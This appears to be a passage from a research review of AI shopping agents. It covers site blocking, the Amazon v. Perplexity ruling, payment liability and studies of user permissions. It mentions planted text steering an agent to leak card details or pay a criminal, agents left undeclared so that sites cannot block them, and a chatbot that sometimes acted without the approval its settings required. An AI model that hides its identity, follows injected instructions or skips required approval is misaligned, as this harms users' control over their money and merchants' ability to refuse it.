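The classifier's score fell from above 0.99 (where 1 is perfect) to between 0.63 and 0.80 on a kind of task it hadn't seen in training. Adding the browser details raised this to at least 0.93. The classifier can only name agents it has been trained on, and an update could change an agent's behaviour. The students were also a narrow group, so the test doesn't measure how often a site would mistake other people, such as screen reader users, for agents.

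With both kinds of data, the classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance. The agents typically finished a whole task within three minutes, so a shop that waits for more certainty may not identify the agent until it is about to pay.

The researchers also switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots. These fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed the tasks. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Wang and colleagues think Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself. If so, the agent that lost access was again one that identified itself. More generally, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) note in *Get In, Decide, Prove* that bot defences do not reliably stop agents.

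Recognising the agent, like checking its signature, would not tell the airline whether the user set a $200 limit.

### Cloudflare's defaults for agents

More than 20% of web domains sit behind Cloudflare, so its default settings can affect agents' access to a large part of the web. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, announced in July 2026 that Cloudflare would divide AI traffic into three categories that every customer could control:

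- **Search** covers programs that index pages to answer later questions.
- **Agent** covers programs that act for a person, usually in real time, including ChatGPT-User and agents that control a browser.
- **Training** covers programs that collect data to train models.

Since 15 September, Cloudflare has blocked Agent and Training traffic by default on pages with adverts on domains new to its service, while still allowing Search traffic. Existing free-plan customers who did not change their settings were also due to get the new defaults, according to FutureCIO (2026). Site owners can choose different settings.

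Cloudflare's reason for the rule is that an advert signals that the owner wants a person to see the page. The rule may affect the research before a purchase more than the purchase itself, because flight comparison sites and hotel review pages often carry adverts, while an airline's booking page may have none. An agent could lose access to independent advice but still read what the seller publishes.

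Cloudflare used to allow verified bots by default, but it now admits them only if the site allows their category. A site that blocks the Agent category can therefore turn away an agent that has proved its identity. Lee and Becker want a web where "being honest about what you do earns you more access, not less", but this will be true for agents only on sites that allow the Agent category.

The July plan would also have blocked Googlebot on sites that refuse AI training, because Google uses the same crawler for search and training. Cloudflare dropped this part in September (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*). *Have it both ways* (Cloudflare, 2026) describes a shared approach with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets a site stay in search results while refusing training. The change concerned crawlers used for both search and training, not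 agents that visit a page for a user.

### How merchants treat declared agents

PARALLAX found higher refusal rates among sites that sell things, though most of the sites it covered don't. The three AI fetchers met refusals on about 29% of the 482 retail sites and 37% of the 83 travel sites, compared with 12% of software and documentation sites. Retail and travel sites also refused the unknown bot more often than average, which suggests they were guarding against automation in general.

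De Valois-Franklin and colleagues studied 555 sites of merchants that two payment processors publicly name as clients. They tried to read each homepage with a simple program that downloads pages and with an automated browser. They openly identified both as part of the research project.

Neither program could read the homepage at 105 sites, or 18.9% (95% confidence interval 15.9% to 22.4%). The rate was 43% for travel (based on only 35 sites), 29% for retail, and 8% for hotels and other hospitality businesses. Some sites timed out or returned an almost empty page, so not every failure was a deliberate refusal. Of the 105 sites, 76 answered both programs with a challenge, a block or an error.

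The researchers did not visit the same sites with an undeclared browser, so their result, unlike PARALLAX's comparison, can't show that declaring caused the failures. Sites may have reacted to the automated software or to the Canadian network it ran on. The programs also carried an unfamiliar name with no signature, and a recognised shopping agent might have failed less often.

They then examined four large merchants in detail: an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service that ships hardware. The airline, resort and hotel refused both declared programs access to the pages with offers. An AI browser assistant could read all three sites when it ran in a person's own browser, with the person present and approving each step. The assistant sent the browser's ordinary label, but its software also differed from that of the declared programs, so this comparison, too, doesn't isolate the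 effect of declaring.

### Getting in without being able to decide

Reading the page was not enough to settle the purchase. For each merchant, the researchers gave the agent a task with seven conditions, such as the total price, the dates and the refund terms. The airline task, which was similar to the $200 flight, called for a return ticket within a fixed budget, with a full refund if the traveller cancelled within 24 hours.

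| Merchant | Conditions the published terms settled | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6 of 7 | Whether cancelling within 24 hours returns the whole fare |
| Resort | 6 of 7 | The total, because the nightly rate didn't mention tax |
| Hotel | 5 of 7 | A mandatory nightly fee, and the cancellation terms |
| Subscription service | 3 of 7 | Several terms, including the cost of hardware, shipping and tax |

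The airline's total was clear and within the budget. But according to one policy page, a traveller could cancel within 24 hours without penalty, while according to another, part of the fare was not refundable. A careful agent would have to ask the user or the airline about the discrepancy, which an agent could miss if it read only the first page before buying.

The hotel's site showed the nightly fee for its default dates but not for the dates in the task, and it left the cancellation terms for the booking confirmation. The subscription service showed the missing prices only in an order process that its robots.txt disallowed for automated visitors.

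An agent needs more information to confirm that an offer is acceptable than to reject it, because one failed condition is enough to reject it. The resort stated its cancellation rule exactly, and the rule didn't meet the user's condition, so the agent could reject the offer without knowing the total.

These judgements are tentative because one AI assistant made them all, using rules it had helped to write. The researchers acknowledge that another reader might decide the airline's 24-hour promise overrides its other page.

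A larger test used fixed rules to check 330 online shops. With the simpler program, the full price could be worked out before checkout at only 18. Missing or vague information about tax was the problem at 137 shops, and about shipping costs at 41. At most of the others, the program couldn't read the necessary page or the rules didn't produce a verdict. A second AI model reviewed a sample of the verdicts on prices and other terms and agreed with only 62%. Most of the errors made shops look less clear than they were, so 18 is probably too low.

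The missing totals may also matter less to a real shopping agent than to these programs, which never opened a cart. An agent that can reach the checkout will often see the tax and shipping there, and it can stop if the total exceeds the limit. But reaching the checkout is unlikely to resolve a contradiction between two refund policies.

De Valois-Franklin and colleagues all work for Evolutionairy AI, the company behind RAILS. The company has a commercial interest in assessing merchants and would benefit if they concluded that their sites were not ready for agents. A business partner that runs a shopping agent supplied two of the three lists from which the 330 shops came. Neither the commercial interest nor the partner's role makes the measurements wrong.

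### A refused page is not a refused payment

None of these studies measured how often an agent's payment fails. PARALLAX skipped login and cart pages, and the merchant researchers never requested a checkout. Gundelach and colleagues visited only homepages, and the agents in *FP-Agent* used a site built for the experiment. The 21% figure is therefore not the share of purchases that agents fail to complete.

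Websites and card issuers refuse agents separately, based on different information. An airline's content delivery network may block an agent before it submits card details, even if the issuer would have approved the charge. If the site lets the agent through, an issuer such as JPMorgan Chase may still block the payment. Cloudflare's classification also separates the two stages, placing checkout actions in a category called Transact, which is not among the three categories that every customer can control.

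Blocking an agent from a page also limits spending less than declining the card it uses. The agent can look for the same flight on a travel site that admits it, or the user can open the airline's page and let the agent continue from there. A declined card can't be used to pay for the ticket, wherever the agent found it.

To measure payment refusals, researchers would have to place real orders. They could have agents and people buy the same item from the same shops with the same kind of card, then record whether the site, the checkout or the card issuer stopped each attempt. This would cost more than loading pages, and some shops' terms forbid agents from buying.

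## Courts and rules: who may refuse an agent and who bears the loss

A shop whose terms forbid agents can try to block them or sue the companies that make them, and Amazon has done both. In August 2026 a US appeals court ruled that Perplexity's shopping assistant probably doesn't break anti-hacking law when it uses Amazon for a customer. The ruling doesn't require Amazon to let the assistant in. It also doesn't decide who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing, which depends mostly on older rules written for people who lend their card to others.

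### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity, an AI company, released a browser called Comet in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does, and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Judge Milan Smith, 2026), the Assistant shops by taking screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sending them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

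Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to send a User-Agent string showing that an agent was active. Such a string would have let Amazon block the Assistant. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

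Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Perplexity called Amazon's demands "legal threats and intimidation to block innovation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

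On 9 March 2026, the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring the Assistant from the store, though it thought the case was close. It found that Perplexity entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The order never took effect because the appeals court paused it on the day it was due to start, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

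### The arguments on each side

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same appeals court decided in 2016. Power Ventures combined people's contacts from several social networks and, with its users' consent, caused messages to be sent on Facebook. The court held it liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the rule that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users voluntarily shared their credentials.

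Amazon argued that Perplexity was in the same position. Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, and Perplexity had written that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Amazon said the Assistant differs from an ordinary browser, which displays pages, because it acts autonomously.

Perplexity replied that its computers had never accessed Amazon's, because Amazon sent each page to the customer's computer and Perplexity received only screenshots from there. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card number at checkout without Apple accessing the shop's computers. It also cited a 2022 district court decision about BrandTotal, whose browser extension copied data that Facebook had already sent to users. The court declined to treat the copying as access to Facebook's computers.

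Perplexity also argued that Amazon was more worried about shoppers seeing fewer adverts than about security, according to FindLaw. Amazon denied this and said it was worried that shoppers would have a worse experience.

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia.

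### The decision of 4 August

The panel lifted the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the judges read "whoever" as a person or a company. They treated the Assistant, however advanced, as a tool, and concluded that the user was the one using it to access Amazon's computers. Perplexity might receive screenshots and send instructions, but doing so did not alone amount to access.

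Neither precedent settled the matter, because the court in *Power Ventures* had assumed access without discussing it, and BrandTotal's extension was more passive than the Assistant. The panel relied instead on how the system works, quoting EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which supported Perplexity. According to the brief, only the user's browser communicates with Amazon's server.

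The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had committed a crime, its customers might be guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to expose shoppers to prosecution.

Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Amazon warned that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the judges found this abstract because customers had chosen to use the Assistant. Perplexity said that Amazon's security expert could not fully reproduce the risks. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon.

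The result depends heavily on the route the data took. If Perplexity ran the same browser on its own servers, with the same customer, permission and purchase, the effect on Amazon's store would be much the same, but Perplexity's computers would contact Amazon's directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* and an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray both warn that this design carries more legal risk. These are lawyers' predictions, because the panel expressly declined to decide cases in which a company has more control over its agent.

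The panel decided only which side was likely to win, based on an early record. It wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left open claims under other areas of law. The decision binds federal courts in the western states the Ninth Circuit covers, but courts elsewhere can disagree with it.

Later in August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

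### Terms of service after the ruling

The panel noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. LinkedIn's user agreement helped it in an earlier dispute with hiQ, a data company. hiQ won an appeals court ruling that copying public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the CFAA. A district court later found that hiQ had breached the user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray. The breach also involved fake profiles, so LinkedIn's contract claim was stronger than one based on automation alone.

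Amazon's terms bind its customers, but it is less clear whether they also bind the maker of a customer's browser. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists other claims the ruling left open. One is tortious interference, which here would mean wrongly causing customers to break their agreement with Amazon. Another is trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property, such as their servers.

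Amazon returned to the district court on 21 September with an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon proves this, it could matter a great deal, because the panel limited its holding to the record before it.

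The ruling could also leave users more exposed, because Amazon might be able to bring claims against them if they are the ones accessing its site. The law professor Eric Goldman raises this possibility in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. He worries that people could face legal trouble unless they check the terms of every site they visit. But he also acknowledges that Amazon had clearly refused these agents and that site operators need some legal power to keep out attackers.

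Amazon has little commercial reason to sue people who want to buy from it. Closing an account or cancelling an order is cheaper than suing. United, for example, has already reserved the right to cancel tickets that unauthorised agents book.

### The right to exclude and the ability to block

A website doesn't need to win a lawsuit before it refuses an agent. On 20 September 2026, ten days after losing its last attempt at the appeals court, Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that the agent's access violated Amazon's terms (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). The popular sites that refused about one in five requests labelled as ChatGPT also did so without going to court.

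Amazon had first asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta declined. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Constantin notes that at launch Meta said Muse cannot see people's passwords or payment methods.

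The right to exclude an agent is of limited use to a site that can't recognise it. Amazon can forbid agents in its terms, but it may not notice one that uses a customer's browser without identifying itself. A site can block an agent that does identify itself, even if the site has no legal claim against the agent's maker.

This gives developers another reason not to declare their agents. Perplexity left out the label that would have made its agent easy to block, and the appeals court found that it had probably not broken the anti-hacking laws. A contract ruling for Amazon could reverse that incentive, but only for agents that Amazon can detect.

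### Actual and apparent authority

Suppose the airline does admit the agent, and the agent books a $240 ticket for a user who set a limit of $200. Whether the user is bound by the purchase is partly a question of agency law, which covers people who act for others. It distinguishes two kinds of authority:

- **Actual authority** is what the person acting reasonably believes the user wants, based on what the user has said or done.
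- **Apparent authority** is what an outsider, such as the airline, reasonably believes the user has allowed, based on something the user did.

The agent has no actual authority to buy the $240 ticket. It may still have apparent authority, because the user supplied the login and the card, and the airline had no notice of the limit.

In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company gave a pilot a credit card to buy fuel for certain flights of its leased jet. He also charged about $89,000 of fuel for charter flights that the company had not authorised. The federal appeals court in New York held the company liable for the charges. The fuel sellers could not tell a permitted purchase from a forbidden one, since both involved the same pilot, card and aircraft.

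By the same reasoning, an airline that knew about the $200 limit would find it hard to argue that it reasonably believed the agent had authority to spend $240. Telling the seller about a limit can therefore protect the user legally as well as technically. AP2 normally hides the maximum price from the airline, which helps the user get a lower fare but also makes it easier for the airline to argue that the agent had apparent authority. The credential provider sees the limit, so the user would have a better argument against a provider that released the money anyway.

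Unlike the pilot, an AI agent is not a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. The Ninth Circuit's description of the Assistant as a tool fits this view. Most US states have also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions.

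Treating the agent as a tool probably makes it harder for the user to get out of the purchase, because a user who runs a program is generally responsible for what it does, much as a shop is responsible for a price its website displays. The user might instead seek compensation from the agent's provider. A human representative who exceeds their authority is liable to the person they represent, but it is unsettled whether an AI provider owes the same duty, and its terms of service may limit what the user can claim.

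### Three purchases that go wrong

US law protects cardholders from unauthorised payments, but defines "unauthorised" differently for credit and debit cards. Regulation Z treats use of a credit card as unauthorised if the user lacks actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit. Regulation E treats a debit card transfer as unauthorised if the person making it lacks actual authority and the account holder gets no benefit. This definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the account holder gave the card or access code, unless the account holder has told the bank that this person is no longer authorised.

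Apparent authority doesn't defeat a claim under the debit rule, which makes that rule look more generous, but its exclusion covers most of the cases that matter here. Under the official commentary, for example, the account holder is fully liable for the transfers when a family member or co-worker receives a card and exceeds the permission that came with it.

The table applies these rules to three purchases. Only the first row is reasonably settled, and the other two apply rules about people by analogy.

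| What happens | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the card details from the agent and books a flight | The user's loss is limited if they report it promptly | The user loses at most $50 |
| The agent books a $240 flight against a $200 limit | The user probably bears the loss | The user probably bears the loss if the airline had no reason to know the limit |
| The agent books a permitted $190 flight with an 11-hour layover | The user bears the loss | The user bears the loss |

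**Stolen credentials.** A debit card user who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it loses at most $50. A user who reports it later can lose up to $500, or more if they do not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it. The bank or the merchant bears the rest, and which of them does often depends on whether the issuer checked the cardholder's identity.

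If planted text makes the agent reveal the card number and a criminal then uses it, the payment looks like ordinary theft. If the text makes the agent pay the criminal directly, the bank could argue that the user chose the agent and gave it the card. The user could answer that Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised when someone obtained the card or code through fraud. The bank's argument seems stronger when the criminal never obtained either, but the rule's drafters were not thinking of software that can be deceived.

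If the agent broke the user's limit by buying the $240 flight with a debit card, the bank has two ways to reject the user's claim. It can argue that the agent is someone to whom the user gave the card, so the exclusion applies, or that the agent is a tool, so the user made the payment. With a credit card, the result is more likely to depend on whether the airline knew about the limit. With either card, the user receives a ticket, so the bank could argue that they benefited from the payment.

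The non-refundable $190 ticket belongs here too, because it breaks one of the user's conditions. Under an aviation rule, US airlines must either hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or let the traveller cancel within 24 hours without penalty, if the traveller books directly at least a week before departure. For many such flights, the user would therefore lose nothing if they noticed the agent's mistake the next morning and cancelled.

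**A permitted but unwanted purchase.** The flight with the long layover meets every condition the user stated, so the agent had actual authority to book it, and the rules on unauthorised payments don't help the user. The same would be true if a human assistant had booked it. The user can ask the airline to make an exception or complain to the agent's provider.

### Disputes under the card networks' rules

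Visa and Mastercard add to these legal rights in their own rules by promising that cardholders won't pay for unauthorised transactions. This removes the $50 liability in most cases of theft, but it helps little when an agent breaks its user's limit, because the dispute is then about whether the transaction was unauthorised.

Both networks also let cardholders dispute purchases they did authorise, for example when goods never arrive or don't match their description. These grounds concern the seller's conduct, so the user has a good case if the airline described the fare as refundable and then refused a refund. But if the agent misread an accurate description, a chargeback would make the airline pay for the agent's mistake.

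Visa's rules for agent payments require providers to enforce the user's limits, so a provider that ignored a $200 limit would break them. That breach could help a bank recover the money from the provider, but it doesn't by itself give the user a right to a refund. When Mastercard's Agent Pay passes the user's limits to a merchant, both sides have more evidence, but a record of the limits doesn't determine which of them should pay.

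### Strong customer authentication in Europe

European law requires the bank to check that the payer is involved. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a person making an electronic payment normally has to prove their identity with two of three things: something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, the authentication must also be tied to a specific amount and payee, and it becomes invalid if either changes. The UK kept essentially the same system after leaving the EU.

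This suits an agent that shops while the user is present. The user sees €190 and the airline's name on their phone and approves the payment. The agent can't use that approval to pay €240. As with a 3-D Secure challenge, the screen may not mention the refund terms.

It is harder to apply to an agent that books at three in the morning. The user may have signed an open mandate for up to €200 at any of three airlines, but at that time there was no exact amount or single payee to approve. There are some ways around this:

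- Banks can skip the check for some payments, including many below €30 and payments to a payee the user has listed as trusted.
- The user can authenticate once to let a merchant take later payments itself, as with a subscription.

Neither is well suited to buying a one-off flight from whichever airline is cheapest. Under the second, though, the user has eight weeks to ask the bank for a refund if they didn't approve an exact amount and the merchant took more than they could reasonably have expected.

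The liability rules also differ from those in the US. If the bank didn't require strong authentication, the user normally bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently. When a user denies authorising a payment, the bank has to prove that it was authenticated, and a record of the card's use does not necessarily prove that the user authorised the payment. But users must protect their security credentials, and a bank might argue that giving a banking password to an agent was gross negligence. It is unclear how courts will treat that argument.

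India is similarly strict. Reserve Bank of India directions that took effect on 1 April 2026 require at least two authentication factors for most digital payments. For payments made without presenting a card, at least one factor must be unique to the transaction. A card issuer or payment provider that ignores the directions must compensate the customer in full for any resulting loss. For recurring payments, customers can authenticate when they set up a mandate, and smaller payments then go through without a new check. An agent could use a similar arrangement for regular purchases, but one-off purchases from unfamiliar sellers would still need the user to authenticate.

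### A mandate as evidence

US and European law both recognise electronic signatures, so a court can't reject a signed mandate merely because it is electronic. How much it proves depends on the dispute:

| Dispute | What a signed mandate could show | Who it would help |
|---|---|---|
| The user denies making the purchase | Whether someone used the user's credential to approve it | The merchant, if a valid mandate exists; the user, if none does |
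| The agent paid $240 | That the user's limit was $200 | The user |
| The agent bought a non-refundable ticket | The refund condition, if the mandate includes it | The user, or the merchant if the condition is missing |
| The agent chose an 11-hour layover | That the flight met all the stated conditions | The merchant |

The third row is the most troubling because the agent drafts the mandate, so an agent that omits the refund condition also creates evidence that the user never asked for one. The user's original request would show the mistake, but it may exist only in the records of the agent's provider, which has a reason to avoid blame. Keeping a copy of the request with the mandate would make such disputes easier to settle, though it would also give more parties access to what the user wrote.

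A mandate is also useful only to someone who has it. In AP2, sending the Payment Mandate to the issuer is optional, even though the issuer usually hears the user's complaint first. Banks may therefore struggle to prove who gave the agent permission, the problem FIS raised. An issuer that receives only an amount and an airline's name has to ask the merchant or the agent's provider for the rest, and either may lose money if the user's claim succeeds.

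## Surveys and deployments: how much purchasing authority people give agents

Few consumers say they would let an agent make a purchase they hadn't approved themselves, and the main consumer products ask for approval of each purchase. The user's approval also makes it easier for a bank to show who permitted the purchase. But in one experiment, participants who had to approve every action accepted about 40% of the actions that went beyond their request.

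### What people say they would allow

*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites an Accenture survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks to an agent, but only about one in ten would let it complete a purchase by itself. Sataua reports a similarly low figure from a survey of US and UK fashion shoppers, released by ACI Worldwide in September 2026. Only 7% would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance, and more than half were uncomfortable with AI buying for them. They most valued price-drop alerts and comparisons between shops, features that leave the payment to the shopper.

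ACI sells payment services, so it benefits if merchants think they need help winning shoppers' trust. But its low figure is close to Accenture's. The two aren't directly comparable, because ACI asked only fashion shoppers and mentioned conditions set in advance.

People may let agents do more with a specific, low-risk purchase than their answers to general questions about AI and money suggest. Shimizu and colleagues showed 15 people descriptions of clothes and hotel rooms and asked how far an agent could go without checking with them. When the item suited the user, the price was normal and the user could return or cancel it, participants let the agent buy automatically in 26 of 63 answers (41%). The participants were pretending to be the user and came mostly from the researchers' own network, so this doesn't mean that 41% of the public would agree.

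### Why OpenAI scaled back checkout inside ChatGPT

OpenAI's first attempt at in-chat purchases provides some evidence of what people do. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let users confirm their shipping details and pay a merchant without leaving ChatGPT. The merchant still handled delivery, returns and customer support, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026).

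OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout in March 2026. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the first version was not flexible enough, and that merchants would use their own checkouts while the company concentrated on helping people find products. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* cites a single-source report by The Information that users researched products in ChatGPT but did not buy them there. *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026), an item in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, puts the buy button's conversion rate below 1%, against an industry average of 3% to 4%.

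Shopify's president told investors in March that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, including ChatGPT. Low sales through Instant Checkout could therefore reflect a shortage of shops as much as a reluctance to pay in a chat window. They are also poor evidence about autonomous buying, because users had to confirm each purchase.

In place of Instant Checkout, shoppers could at first either follow a product to the merchant's own site or use an app that the merchant had built inside ChatGPT. Walmart's app, for example, lets customers link their Walmart account, use its loyalty programme and pay through Walmart. Most merchants with such apps still appeared to send customers to their own sites to pay, according to Forrester's *Agentic Payments In B2C Commerce*. Instant Checkout may not have disappeared completely. TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping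 on discovery* notes that OpenAI's documentation still listed it as available to approved partners.

These changes gave merchants back control of the checkout. An airline that runs its own checkout can show its refund terms and require the customer to accept them. But an agent then has to get through a different checkout at every shop.

### What current products ask of the user

OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It is available through dots, OpenAI's personal agents, to US subscribers on the ChatGPT Pro plan. A purchase works as follows, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*:

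1. The user adds a card once.
2. The agent prepares a purchase, and the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card.
3. The user approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check.
4. The card network issues a token, and the agent's purchase is charged to the real card.

Because the token comes only after the user approves, planted text can't make the agent pay through the wallet without that approval, but it can still influence what the agent proposes. Unlike Instant Checkout, the wallet works with existing checkouts, but merchants' fraud filters may reject the payment. OpenAI therefore asks merchants to recognise signed requests from agents and to work with their payment companies to identify agents' purchases.

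Meta's Muse also presents each purchase for final approval. Mastercard's virtual card for agents lets the user skip this step. OpenAI plans to allow this too, with users pre-approving purchases by setting spending limits, categories or time periods, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026).

An agent may act without asking the user even when its settings require approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined how five commercial agents handled permissions in May and June. ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked before every action covered by a permission, and users could not approve actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser. Claude's chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but it sometimes inferred permission from the user's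 request, as when it created an email draft.

These tests covered actions such as reading and sending email, and they came before ChatGPT Wallet. For payments, an approval step is an external limit if the card network won't issue a token without the user's fingerprint, but it is only an instruction if the model decides whether to ask.

### The flight under three kinds of permission

A user who wants a refundable flight for at most $200 could approve the ticket personally, set a price ceiling for this trip, or give the agent standing permission to book a similar trip every month.

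| Permission | What the user must decide | What can go wrong | Who outside the agent could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each purchase | Whether this particular $190 ticket is acceptable | The user misses that the fare is non-refundable, or is asleep when a cheap fare appears | The wallet provider or card network, by refusing to pay without approval |
| Price ceiling | The $200 maximum, and perhaps the airline and a deadline | The agent buys a non-refundable ticket, or pays $190 when a suitable one costs $150 | The issuer or network can block a $240 charge, but not a bad choice under $200 |
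| Standing permission | Rules for trips the user hasn't planned yet | The agent repeats a mistake every month, or books a trip the user no longer wants | The issuer or network, once the total reaches a cap or the user cancels the card |

An airline could catch the non-refundable fare under any of the three if it received the user's refund condition in a form its software could check. The airline can also refuse the booking. United's November policy restricts agents booking through travel agencies and aggregators or on its own site, so a user's approval may not be enough for an agent to complete a purchase.

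With a price ceiling, the user decides once and the agent can act later while the user is away, as in AP2's flow for absent users. Standing permission requires the least attention from the user, but they have to anticipate more. "Under $200 each time" may be a good rule until a family emergency makes a $260 fare worth buying, or the user moves house and no longer needs the trip.

Standing permission also makes responsibility harder to settle, because nobody reviews the purchase beforehand. When Sataua asked Mastercard who would be responsible for an agent's incorrect or unauthorised purchase, the company pointed to its record of the user's instructions but did not say who would ultimately bear the loss.

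### Do people's own rules prevent overreach?

One way to reduce prompts is to let users write general rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in August with 113 people who did not work in software, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Each person supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and other errands. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as adding $12 travel insurance or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

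Participants used one of three systems. The first asked them to approve every action. In the second, a language model approved some actions and referred the rest, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. In the third, participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

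| System | Unrequested actions blocked | Average prompts | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews first | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The users' own rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, the share of unrequested actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with individual approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than with the model's review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but once Yan included the time users spent setting the rules, the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

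The main reason is that people rarely used the rules to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 on spending money. When the agent asked, they usually agreed. Participants with their own rules approved 61% of prompts for both the insurance and the lounge pass, compared with 35% and 32% for those who were asked about every action. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under their own rules.

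The timings don't support habit as an explanation. Yan's totals work out at about nine seconds per prompt for people with their own rules and eight for those who approved everything, so the first group wasn't clicking through faster, and it also saw fewer prompts. Setting the rules may have made people feel that the agent was already under control, but the experiment can't show this. The groups' approval rates are also hard to compare, because people who chose "never" or "allow" didn't see the relevant prompts.

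Some participants may have decided that the unrequested $12 insurance was a good idea, and none of them was spending real money. But participants also approved some actions that they had said before the task the agent should never take. Their rules referred such actions to them in 56 cases, and they approved 24.

The categories were probably also too broad. "Never spend money" would block the lounge pass, but also the airport ride that the user had requested. A limit such as "$200 for this flight" lets the agent do its job and leaves less to decide later. Yan suggests letting people write rules by recipient, amount or purpose.

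### When should an agent ask before buying?

A good product could ask only about purchases that the user would want to check. *Preference Is Not Permission*, published in October by researchers at the fashion company ZOZO, investigates which purchases those are. Shimizu and colleagues wrote 270 cases based on real reviews of clothes and hotels. They started with an attractive offer and usually changed one thing at a time: how well the item suited the user, whether its description answered the user's main concern, whether the user could undo the purchase, the price, or how soon it might sell out.

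The 15 participants chose between "don't buy", "confirm first" and "buy automatically". They let the agent buy automatically in 50% of hotel cases and 25% of fashion cases, but they often disagreed about the same case. Their agreement was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a single default for every user, the agent would therefore ask some people for confirmation too often and others too rarely.

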